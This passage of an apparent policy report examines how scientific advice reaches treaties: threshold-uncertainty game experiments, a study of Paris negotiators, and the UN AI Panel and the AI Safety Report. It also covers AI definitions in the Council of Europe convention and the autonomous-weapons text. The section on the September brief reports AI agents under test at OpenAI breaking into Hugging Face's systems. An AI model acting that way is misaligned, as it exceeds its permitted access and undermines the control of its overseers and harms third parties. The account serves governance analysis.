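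Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they could not spend. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each of the ten players received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the total fell below a threshold, every player lost €15.

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everybody knows it. If each player buys 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, each spends €6, receives €7.50, and goes home with €32.50. If they all stop at the cheap chips, the group misses the threshold and each player goes home with €20. A player who cheats by buying 14 chips while the others each buy 15 saves €1 but loses €15.05. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case nature itself enforces the agreement.

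If the threshold could instead be any number from 100 to 200, with equal probability, the group needs 200 chips to be safe. Buying them would leave each player with €30, still much better than €20. But a single expensive chip now lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that, plus the usual €0.05, but pays €1 for the chip. Each player therefore does better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

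If the range of possible thresholds is *R* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15 ÷ *R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This equals the chip's price of €1 when *R* is 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg call this width the dividing line, and predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was narrower and fail when it was wider. The average threshold was 150 in every version, so only the width changed.

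| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the last chip needed for safety | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought what they had pledged, or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three wider versions, hardly any group had any chance of avoiding it.

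Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect in the earlier experiment, because a player who knows the threshold still risks at least €10 to save €1, even if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

### What the games imply for expert advice

If governments behave like these players, scientists may help an agreement more by working out where a danger begins than by settling exactly how bad it will be. They would also have to narrow the range a long way, because no group avoided the danger even when the range shrank by 80 percent, from 100–200 to 140–160.

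The severity of the danger can still matter. The players were unsure about the loss, which is different from learning that it is larger than they thought. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, doubling the loss to €30 would move the dividing line to 31.6 chips, so groups facing a range of 135 to 165 should cooperate. Cutting the price of the expensive chips to €0.60 would have a similar effect, moving the line to 27.3. The engineers on the ozone treaty's panels supplied information about the cost of action when they showed which uses of CFCs industry could replace.

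Scientists often cannot even say how likely each possible threshold is. In *On the Provision of Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know these probabilities. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. An uncertain threshold still seems to be better than none, since Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that groups contributed more when they knew that a threshold existed somewhere than when there was none.

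These were mostly one-off decisions, whereas climate scientists revise their estimates while governments are negotiating. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore had 240 people in Western Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025). Each player started with $40 and lost 90 percent of what remained if the group's total fell short of the threshold. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed.

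| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The sharper warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups per condition the increase was not statistically significant. About half of it came from the change in range rather than from higher contributions, since a total of $124 would have given a 52 percent chance even under the original range. Most groups aimed for the middle of the new range, which cost $20 per player. Only two of the ten reached $132, the total that guaranteed success, which cost $22 per player.

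Barrett and Dannenberg add that warnings of a tipping point tend to arrive late, when there may be little time left to act. They recommend enforcement that doesn't depend on nature, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The ozone negotiators reached an agreement without ever having a safe limit to aim for.

### Forecasts shown to negotiators in Paris

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) had a much more relevant sample in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. They interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the Paris conference. Over half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

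The interviewers first asked how likely four ranges of warming by 2100 were if countries carried out their national plans. The median answer for warming below 2 °C was 8 percent, at the conference that adopted a goal of "well below" that level. The interviewers then described one path for future emissions and showed what 30 climate models predicted for it. Each person saw one of three charts, chosen at random:

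- a box covering the central 90 percent of the models' results, with a line for the average
- the same box, with a dot for each model outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model

Finally, the policymakers gave probabilities again, this time for the path they had just seen. About 19 percent adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61 percent moved towards it, and 18 percent did not change their answers. By the researchers' measure, the average gap between the policymakers' answers and the forecast shrank by only about a fifth.

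The chart with a dot for every model brought policymakers' answers closer to the forecast, except for warming above 4 °C. It had no such effect on a comparison group of more than 100 European business students, who were preparing to play delegates in a mock climate negotiation. The students started with similar beliefs but followed the forecasts more closely than the policymakers did. A scientific panel that tests its charts only on students could therefore choose the wrong one for policymakers.

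Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers at the conference, though the difference was small on some measures. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may hesitate to give a probability that conflicts with their country's position. But in their supplementary results, negotiators from vulnerable countries, emerging economies and the largest emitters were no further from the forecasts than other policymakers from those countries. If government instructions explained the difference, it should have appeared there too.

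Some of the resistance may also have been reasonable. The first question left emissions after 2030 open and the second specified them, so respondents who doubted the specified path may have let that doubt affect their answers. A spread of model results is also not quite a set of probabilities, because models can share the same mistakes, as the ozone modellers warned at Würzburg. Only 18 percent of respondents gave first answers that added up to 100 percent, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

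### Whether officials act on research

The best evidence that information changes an official decision comes from Brazil. In the first of two experiments in *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered 764 municipal officials the results of a study on early childhood programmes, and chose partly at random who received them. On average, the officials who saw the results shifted their views towards the findings, and shifted further when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their views.

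The second experiment followed 1,818 mayors who attended a convention. The researchers randomly invited about half of them to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the towns in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood that a town sent them by 10 percentage points, and the average increase across all the mayors invited was about 4 points.

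The letters were cheap, and a mayor could order them without anyone's consent. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether officials care how good the evidence is. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 American local government employees to choose between invented programmes whose features varied at random. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Having evidence from a randomised trial rather than a focus group added only 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while having favourable rather than unfavourable politics added 9. Employees also thought that studies with large effects were more rigorous, even when nothing else about the studies had changed.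 Less than 1 percent of the people contacted took part, so the participants may have been unusually interested in research.

By contrast, Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (2025) reports that strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale among 232 elected local officials, while weak evidence had little effect. The strong messages drew on several large studies, and the weak ones on a small study or an anecdote. The messages also differed in content, so officials may have responded to what the studies found rather than to the quality of the evidence. Spohn and colleagues varied each feature separately, which makes their result easier to interpret. Nakajima's (2021) result falls between these two, since American education officials preferred larger studies but had no preference for experiments over other methods.

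Officials in the experiment by Spohn and colleagues were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points or statistical units. This supports one part of Litfin and Jasanoff's argument, that the choice of unit can influence a decision before anyone disputes the facts.

Extra evidence does not always overcome prior attitudes. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and his colleagues found that 954 Danish politicians relied on their attitudes more when they received more evidence, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Training may help somewhat. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (2026), Pereira and Zelizer surveyed 3,521 local politicians and offered a course to some of them at random. The course improved their understanding of statistics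 and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political incentives still affected how they used it.

The main experiment on artificial intelligence tested what gets legislators' attention. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. The researchers report in The Living Library that stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with basic information about the organisation, and that expert information did about as well. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, so the results don't show whether the emails increased support for a law.

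Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable experiment with diplomats negotiating over AI. Campaigners keep records of their own briefings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes a campaign group's meetings with British parliamentarians, some of whom later co-sponsored an amendment on AI emergencies. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether those members would have supported the amendment without the meetings.

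### From students to delegations

The students in the threshold games had no reason to doubt the range they were given, because the experimenter had set it. Governments get their figures from scientists, whom they may not trust. In 1959 American and Soviet seismologists could not agree on how to convert an explosion's energy into a magnitude. The games therefore show what may happen once everyone accepts a number, but not how they come to accept it.

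The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games were also identical, so an equal split was the obvious choice. The mackerel states had a published danger level for the stock but still overfished it, largely because they could not agree on shares. But the games may also make agreement look harder than it is, because pledges were not binding and players could not write penalties into a treaty.

Small stakes are a less obvious problem. A student risking €15 may gamble more freely than a finance ministry, but a ministry also faces lobbies and elections, which laboratory experiments don't reproduce. The Paris study gives a more direct reason to be cautious about using students to represent policymakers, because students trained to act as delegates took up scientific information more readily than real policymakers did.

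A delegate who changes their mind must still follow instructions. Before the treaty text changes, somebody has to persuade the ministry at home, a delegation has to propose the wording, and the other governments have to accept it. Suppose ten governments oppose a clause, and a scientific briefing gives each a 60 percent chance of dropping its objection. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. In practice governments watch one another, so if one leading state drops its objection, several others may follow. Either way, an average change in belief is weak evidence of whether a clause will survive a negotiation that requires consensus.

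Experiments could measure effects on treaty text more directly. In the exercise Sebenius described, experienced negotiators bargained repeatedly over the same deal with fixed confidential instructions. Researchers could give an expert paper to a random half of such groups, then compare the definitions, numbers and revision clauses the groups write. Researchers can also randomize briefings in working institutions. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of an American state legislature, each on four real bills he drew at random from a set of sixteen.

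## International AI assessments: what they are mandated to do and what they have done

Most of the evidence so far comes from treaties that governments had already finished. Two international groups of experts, however, are advising governments on artificial intelligence before any worldwide treaty on its risks exists. One group writes the International AI Safety Report and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and neither may recommend policies. Researchers can record who chose the experts, what governments told them to do and what they wrote, and later compare these records with any treaty that governments sign.

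### The International AI Safety Report

The first assessment began at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025, two short updates in October and November 2025, and a second full report in February 2026.

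For the first full report, thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. About a hundred experts took part, including these nominees. The nominees commented on drafts, but the writers decided on the content. Governments don't approve the text line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries.

The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement topic by topic. The 2025 report, for example, says that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and mainly its risks.

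The United States supported the 2025 report but declined to back the 2026 one. At a public session in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio was asked what had changed between the two reports. He pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents, which can work for long periods and use passwords and the internet with little supervision.

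### How governments set up the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they think them necessary. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

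The resolution also restricts the Panel to non-military AI, a limit that grew over successive drafts. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military" described only the subject of an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the next draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The draft of 17 July extended the limit to the Panel's own activities, and the final text kept it. Governments therefore settled the scope of the scientists' work before the Panel had any members.

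Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to have more say in choosing its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left the Panel to write its own.

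The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes. This would have put objections on record without changing the findings. The resolution does not provide for such a council.

Oweke also writes that governments didn't want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its *FAQ* that this office now coordinates the secretariat, but that the secretariat doesn't direct the Panel's scientific work and the UN doesn't review or approve the Panel's findings.

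More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's AI panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men by 117 votes to 2, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States, which had let the resolution pass six months earlier, now called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Panel includes two Chinese members and, despite their government's opposition, two Americans.

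| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair's team recruits writers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes | About 100 experts, including the advisers, contribute under one chair | The 40 members, with editing help from UN University staff |
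| Government approval of the text | None | None |
| How disagreement appears | Topic by topic in the text | A general disclaimer in the first report; a short account of rival views in the first brief |
| What the experts leave out | Policy recommendations, and AI that is not general-purpose | Policy recommendations, and military AI |
| Governments that stood aside | United States, from the 2026 report | United States and Paraguay voted against the members; Tunisia and Ukraine abstained |

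### The preliminary report of July 2026

In March the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half.

The main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. The members also wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

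Figures like these quickly become outdated. The members cited research that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and Ressa said at the launch that the report's numbers went only through May.

The Panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to be useful. The International AI Safety Report had used the same phrase in January 2025, and the Panel cites its 2026 edition to support several points. Agreement between the two assessments therefore does little to confirm either, especially as Bengio has led both.

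It is hard to tell how far the 40 members agreed. A disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. But Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on" at the launch, according to a United Nations transcript. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the members smoothed over differences they were mandated to document. They want the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions and explain how it treats minority views. Britain had asked for something similar on the day of the appointments.

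The report's definition of AI adapts earlier wording from the OECD and the European Union. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that each revision has further obscured the people who design these systems. The borrowing will complicate later text comparisons, because if a treaty defines AI much as the Panel does, its drafters may have taken the words from those older government texts.

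### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

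According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system.

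The members concluded that stopping these agents does not ensure that people will keep control of more capable ones. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They noted that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Instead of making recommendations, they reviewed practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

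The Panel's brief says that no country sees enough incidents and then that aviation has a reporting system, so readers can guess what the members think would help. This is about as far as the mandate allows them to go. The members also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term the UN normally uses for questions of war and peace. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI, which shows that the Panel has access to diplomats but not that they have acted on the brief.

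The Panel's definition of "loss of control" is probably the most useful part for someone drafting a treaty. It covers any situation in which people cannot depend on being able to steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The 2025 International AI Safety Report defined the term more narrowly, as hypothetical future cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. If a company could not reliably stop its agents for a week but then succeeded, the event would fit only the Panel's definition. A treaty requiring states to report every loss of control would therefore cover many more events if it used the Panel's wording.

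### Conflicts of interest

The resolution requires candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep doing so, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

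Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July that the Panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and that it had published no declarations by individual members. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. Other scientific bodies differ in whether they publish their experts' declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

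Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The brief was hardly lenient towards OpenAI, despite the suspicion of leniency that such ties might raise. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt the members' integrity, but they observe that the July report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Published declarations would help outsiders judge both concerns, though they would not explain how the Panel chose its priorities.

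### Evidence that companies control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also depends on the AI industry for facts. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. The Panel says government experts mostly receive the test results developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel's own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, and that the Panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

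For the September brief, the Panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face together with an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. That is a better basis than company statements alone. A company's admission that its safeguards failed is also more believable than a claim that they worked. But such admissions can also benefit the company, because a story about startling machine behaviour makes its product seem powerful. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make this argument about the whole industry in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

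Scientists who advised on earlier treaties often had ways to check what they were told. A seismometer in Norway can record an explosion in another country without that country's permission. ICCAT's scientists could check reported tuna catches against the number of boats. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company has released it, but they need the company's consent to examine one it uses only internally.

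The ozone treaty's technical panels are a closer parallel, since they also depended on what industry knew. But those panels started work after governments had agreed to cut CFCs, so companies had a strong reason to help find substitutes. AI companies face no comparable international limit and have less to gain from sharing what they know.

### Whether AI experts form an epistemic community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a group whose members share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. AI researchers as a whole do not meet this definition. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

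Severin Field's smaller survey, published in 2025, helps explain the spread. The 111 experts he surveyed fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Still, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some experts' views.

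The Panel's members seem more united. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". If so, they agreed far more than the seismologists of 1959, whose positions all matched their nationality. But this is a co-chair's account of her own group. The Panel also fails the fourth criterion, because governments have forbidden it to pursue a policy.

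Public dissent from the September brief concerns two of the other criteria. On causes, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts followed logically from a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They blame corporate conduct and would rely on legal liability, which the Panel discusses but considers difficult to apply to advanced AI. The two explanations overlap more than the critics suggest, since the Panel also says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and includes a permissive environment among its three conditions.

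The disagreement about validity is more fundamental. The Panel treats the messages and reasoning that agents wrote during the incident as evidence of what the agents were pursuing. The three critics think such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should read motives into it. Until researchers agree on what such text can prove, they may reach different conclusions about the same incident.

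A smaller network, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, fits Haas's definition better. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have convened these invitation-only meetings of Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September, in Venice, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that countries could verify.

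These scientists share a value (human control), a causal belief (that advanced systems could escape it) and a policy aim. They have less in common on tests of validity, because there is no accepted way to establish that a system has crossed a red line. Since the organisers choose whom to invite, agreement at the meetings is weak evidence of agreement in the wider field. But the participants have signed dated statements, so researchers already have a record of who the members were and what they believed before any treaty. Haas recommended this kind of evidence, and few of the older cases have it.

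AI therefore appears to have at least one epistemic community, along with critics who may belong to another. Bengio's leading part in the Dialogues, the International AI Safety Report and the Panel will make influence harder to trace. If a future treaty contains a red line on self-improving systems, it could have come through any of the three.

### A mandate without a design task

Scientists whose work influenced other treaties often had more specific instructions. The test-ban seismologists, the ozone modellers at Würzburg and the team behind RAINS all had to design something or compare options for a draft, which gave negotiators material they could adapt for the treaty text.

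The AI panel has to summarise existing research. It presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year and is open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The first meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue has no power to regulate, and the document it produces is a summary by its two co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate.

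The lack of treaty negotiations may limit the AI panel's influence less than the lack of a mandate to design parts of a treaty. The seismologists worked for most of two decades before serious talks began, but by then they had a plan to give the negotiators. The AI panel has published a usable definition of loss of control, but it has not proposed a capability threshold, a list of dangerous uses or a way to monitor compliance. Negotiators who needed numbers or lists would find little in its work. If states agree on a treaty with a revision clause, the panel's yearly reports could inform revisions, as the ozone assessments do.

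Governments could change this fairly easily. The Panel plans a brief on how well existing AI rules work and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from member states.

### Authority and drafting

Bengio defends the ban on recommendations, arguing that they would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa says the report is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribes nothing. Research on other assessments supports part of this argument, since governments pay more attention to reports they consider fair. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, which makes it hard to dismiss as the voice of one region. The report also does not need government approval, which protects its findings from the kind of bargaining that removed figures from the climate panel's summary in 2014.

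So far, however, the United States, where much of the most advanced AI is developed, has not been persuaded by the Panel's neutrality. Its government objected to the UN's role in AI before the Panel had written anything. Because the Panel does not need government approval, no state has accepted its findings sentence by sentence, and any state can dispute them later.

The stronger objection is that somebody still has to write the treaty clauses. The Panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff they need. Such governments can read a scientific summary but may struggle to turn it into a definition or an inspection rule. The United States, China, the European Union and the AI companies have specialists who can. A report that leaves all drafting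 to others may therefore be most useful to the governments that already have this expertise.

At the launch, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. Keeping the Panel out of that decision is reasonable, but governments could ask a separate technical group to work out how such a body would operate. The ozone treaty's separate scientific and technical panels are a precedent.

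The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May of that year. The resolution instructs the Dialogue's co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which is the closest thing to a negotiation in the Panel's mandate. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. During that review, the governments the Panel is writing for may also decide, through the General Assembly, whether the Panel continues.

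## AI agreements and drafts: which expert wording has reached them

Some expert wording on AI is already in texts that governments have agreed on. Only one of these is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024. Another is a non-binding set of "elements" for possible rules on autonomous weapons. All other expert wording exists only in proposals, including those for red lines on dangerous capabilities, international limits on the computing power used to train a model, and ways to check that countries comply with both.

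### The OECD definition in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, but does not count towards those three because it is not a member state. In mid-2026 the convention had been adopted but did not yet bind anyone. A table from that time in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date for entry into force, and lists Canada,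 Israel, Japan and Iceland as having signed but not ratified.

Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2018 the OECD brought together more than fifty experts from governments, companies, universities and trade unions, and in 2019 adopted a definition based on their work. It revised the definition in November 2023, after generative AI made the old wording look dated.

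| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | Article 2 of the convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | As in 2023 |
| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Infers from its input how to generate outputs, which now include "content" | As in 2023 |
| Effect on surroundings | Influences them | "Can influence" them | "May influence" them |
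| Behaviour over time | Varying levels of autonomy | Varying autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment | As in 2023 |

The revision dropped "human-defined" because the term was too narrow. A system can pick up a goal from its training data without anyone writing it down. Stuart Russell, who helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, was one of three people who explained the changes for the OECD.

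The convention's drafters began with a different definition. Their January 2023 draft covered algorithmic systems that use statistical or other mathematical techniques for tasks normally requiring human intelligence. They later replaced it with the OECD's text, changing only one word of substance, "can" to "may". The convention's official explanatory report acknowledges the source, which makes the borrowing clearer than in most treaties. It cites the quality of the work by the OECD and its experts, and the wish to use the same terms as other countries.

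The second reason may have mattered more. The OECD's member governments had already approved the wording, and many of them were also negotiating the convention. The European Union was putting nearly the same definition into its AI Act. Governments therefore gave up very little by accepting the experts' wording in the convention.

Governments made the important decisions about scope in Article 3. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention doesn't cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Although the definition covers both military targeting systems and company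 chatbots, the convention doesn't apply to the targeting systems and may apply only loosely to the chatbots.

The treaty has no numbers or lists that experts could have supplied. Every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect, so the treaty's definition will be harder to update than the OECD's, which governments revised after four years.

### Technical terms in the autonomous weapons text

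Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of governmental experts, made up largely of diplomats and officials, met formally for thirty days to work on a "rolling text". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that under its mandate the group was to draw on legal, military and technological expertise.

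The best-known phrase in the text comes from the US Defense Department, which in 2012 defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same words in its definition, and ICRC (2026) adds that the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) compares such definitions with the chair's, which adds the step "identify".

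Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists supplied more of the vocabulary in the operating rules. The fullest example is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

| Term | Background | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Select and engage | American defence policy | Drafts and the final text of September 2026, with "identify" added |
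| Functionally integrated | Engineering | Drafts of December 2025 and June 2026; replaced in September |
| Real-time machine learning | Computer science | December 2025 draft |
| Automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) | Psychology | December 2025 draft |
| Self-deactivation | A 1996 protocol on mines | December 2025 draft |
| Traceability and explainability | Software engineering and AI research | July 2026 draft |
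| Target profile (the features that trigger an attack) | Policy research by a campaign group | A clause the Red Cross proposed in August 2026 |

The December draft puts most of these terms in clauses with "should", so they express expectations rather than obligations. Under the draft, for instance, states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through real-time machine learning. They should also limit how long and over what area it operates and how many times it attacks, but the draft gives no figures for these limits.

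It is difficult to credit particular experts with terms such as "automation bias", which has been in the psychology literature since the 1990s and which a delegate could have met anywhere. One proposal that can be traced is in a paper Brazil submitted in 2025 on using a robotics standard from the engineers' association IEEE, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The December draft doesn't mention the standard.

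*Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, proposed the "target profile" as a building block for defining these weapons. The term is not in the December draft, but a similar idea shaped the final discussions. On 4 September 2026 the chair recorded an understanding, preserved in a United Nations transcript, that distinguishes between soldiers picking out a particular enemy formation and soldiers giving the system a category, such as tanks, and letting it work out which objects fit. Giving the system a category does not exempt a weapon from the group's description.

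### What changed in the final week

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report's final description of an autonomous weapon covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new wording had the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations might interpret in different ways.

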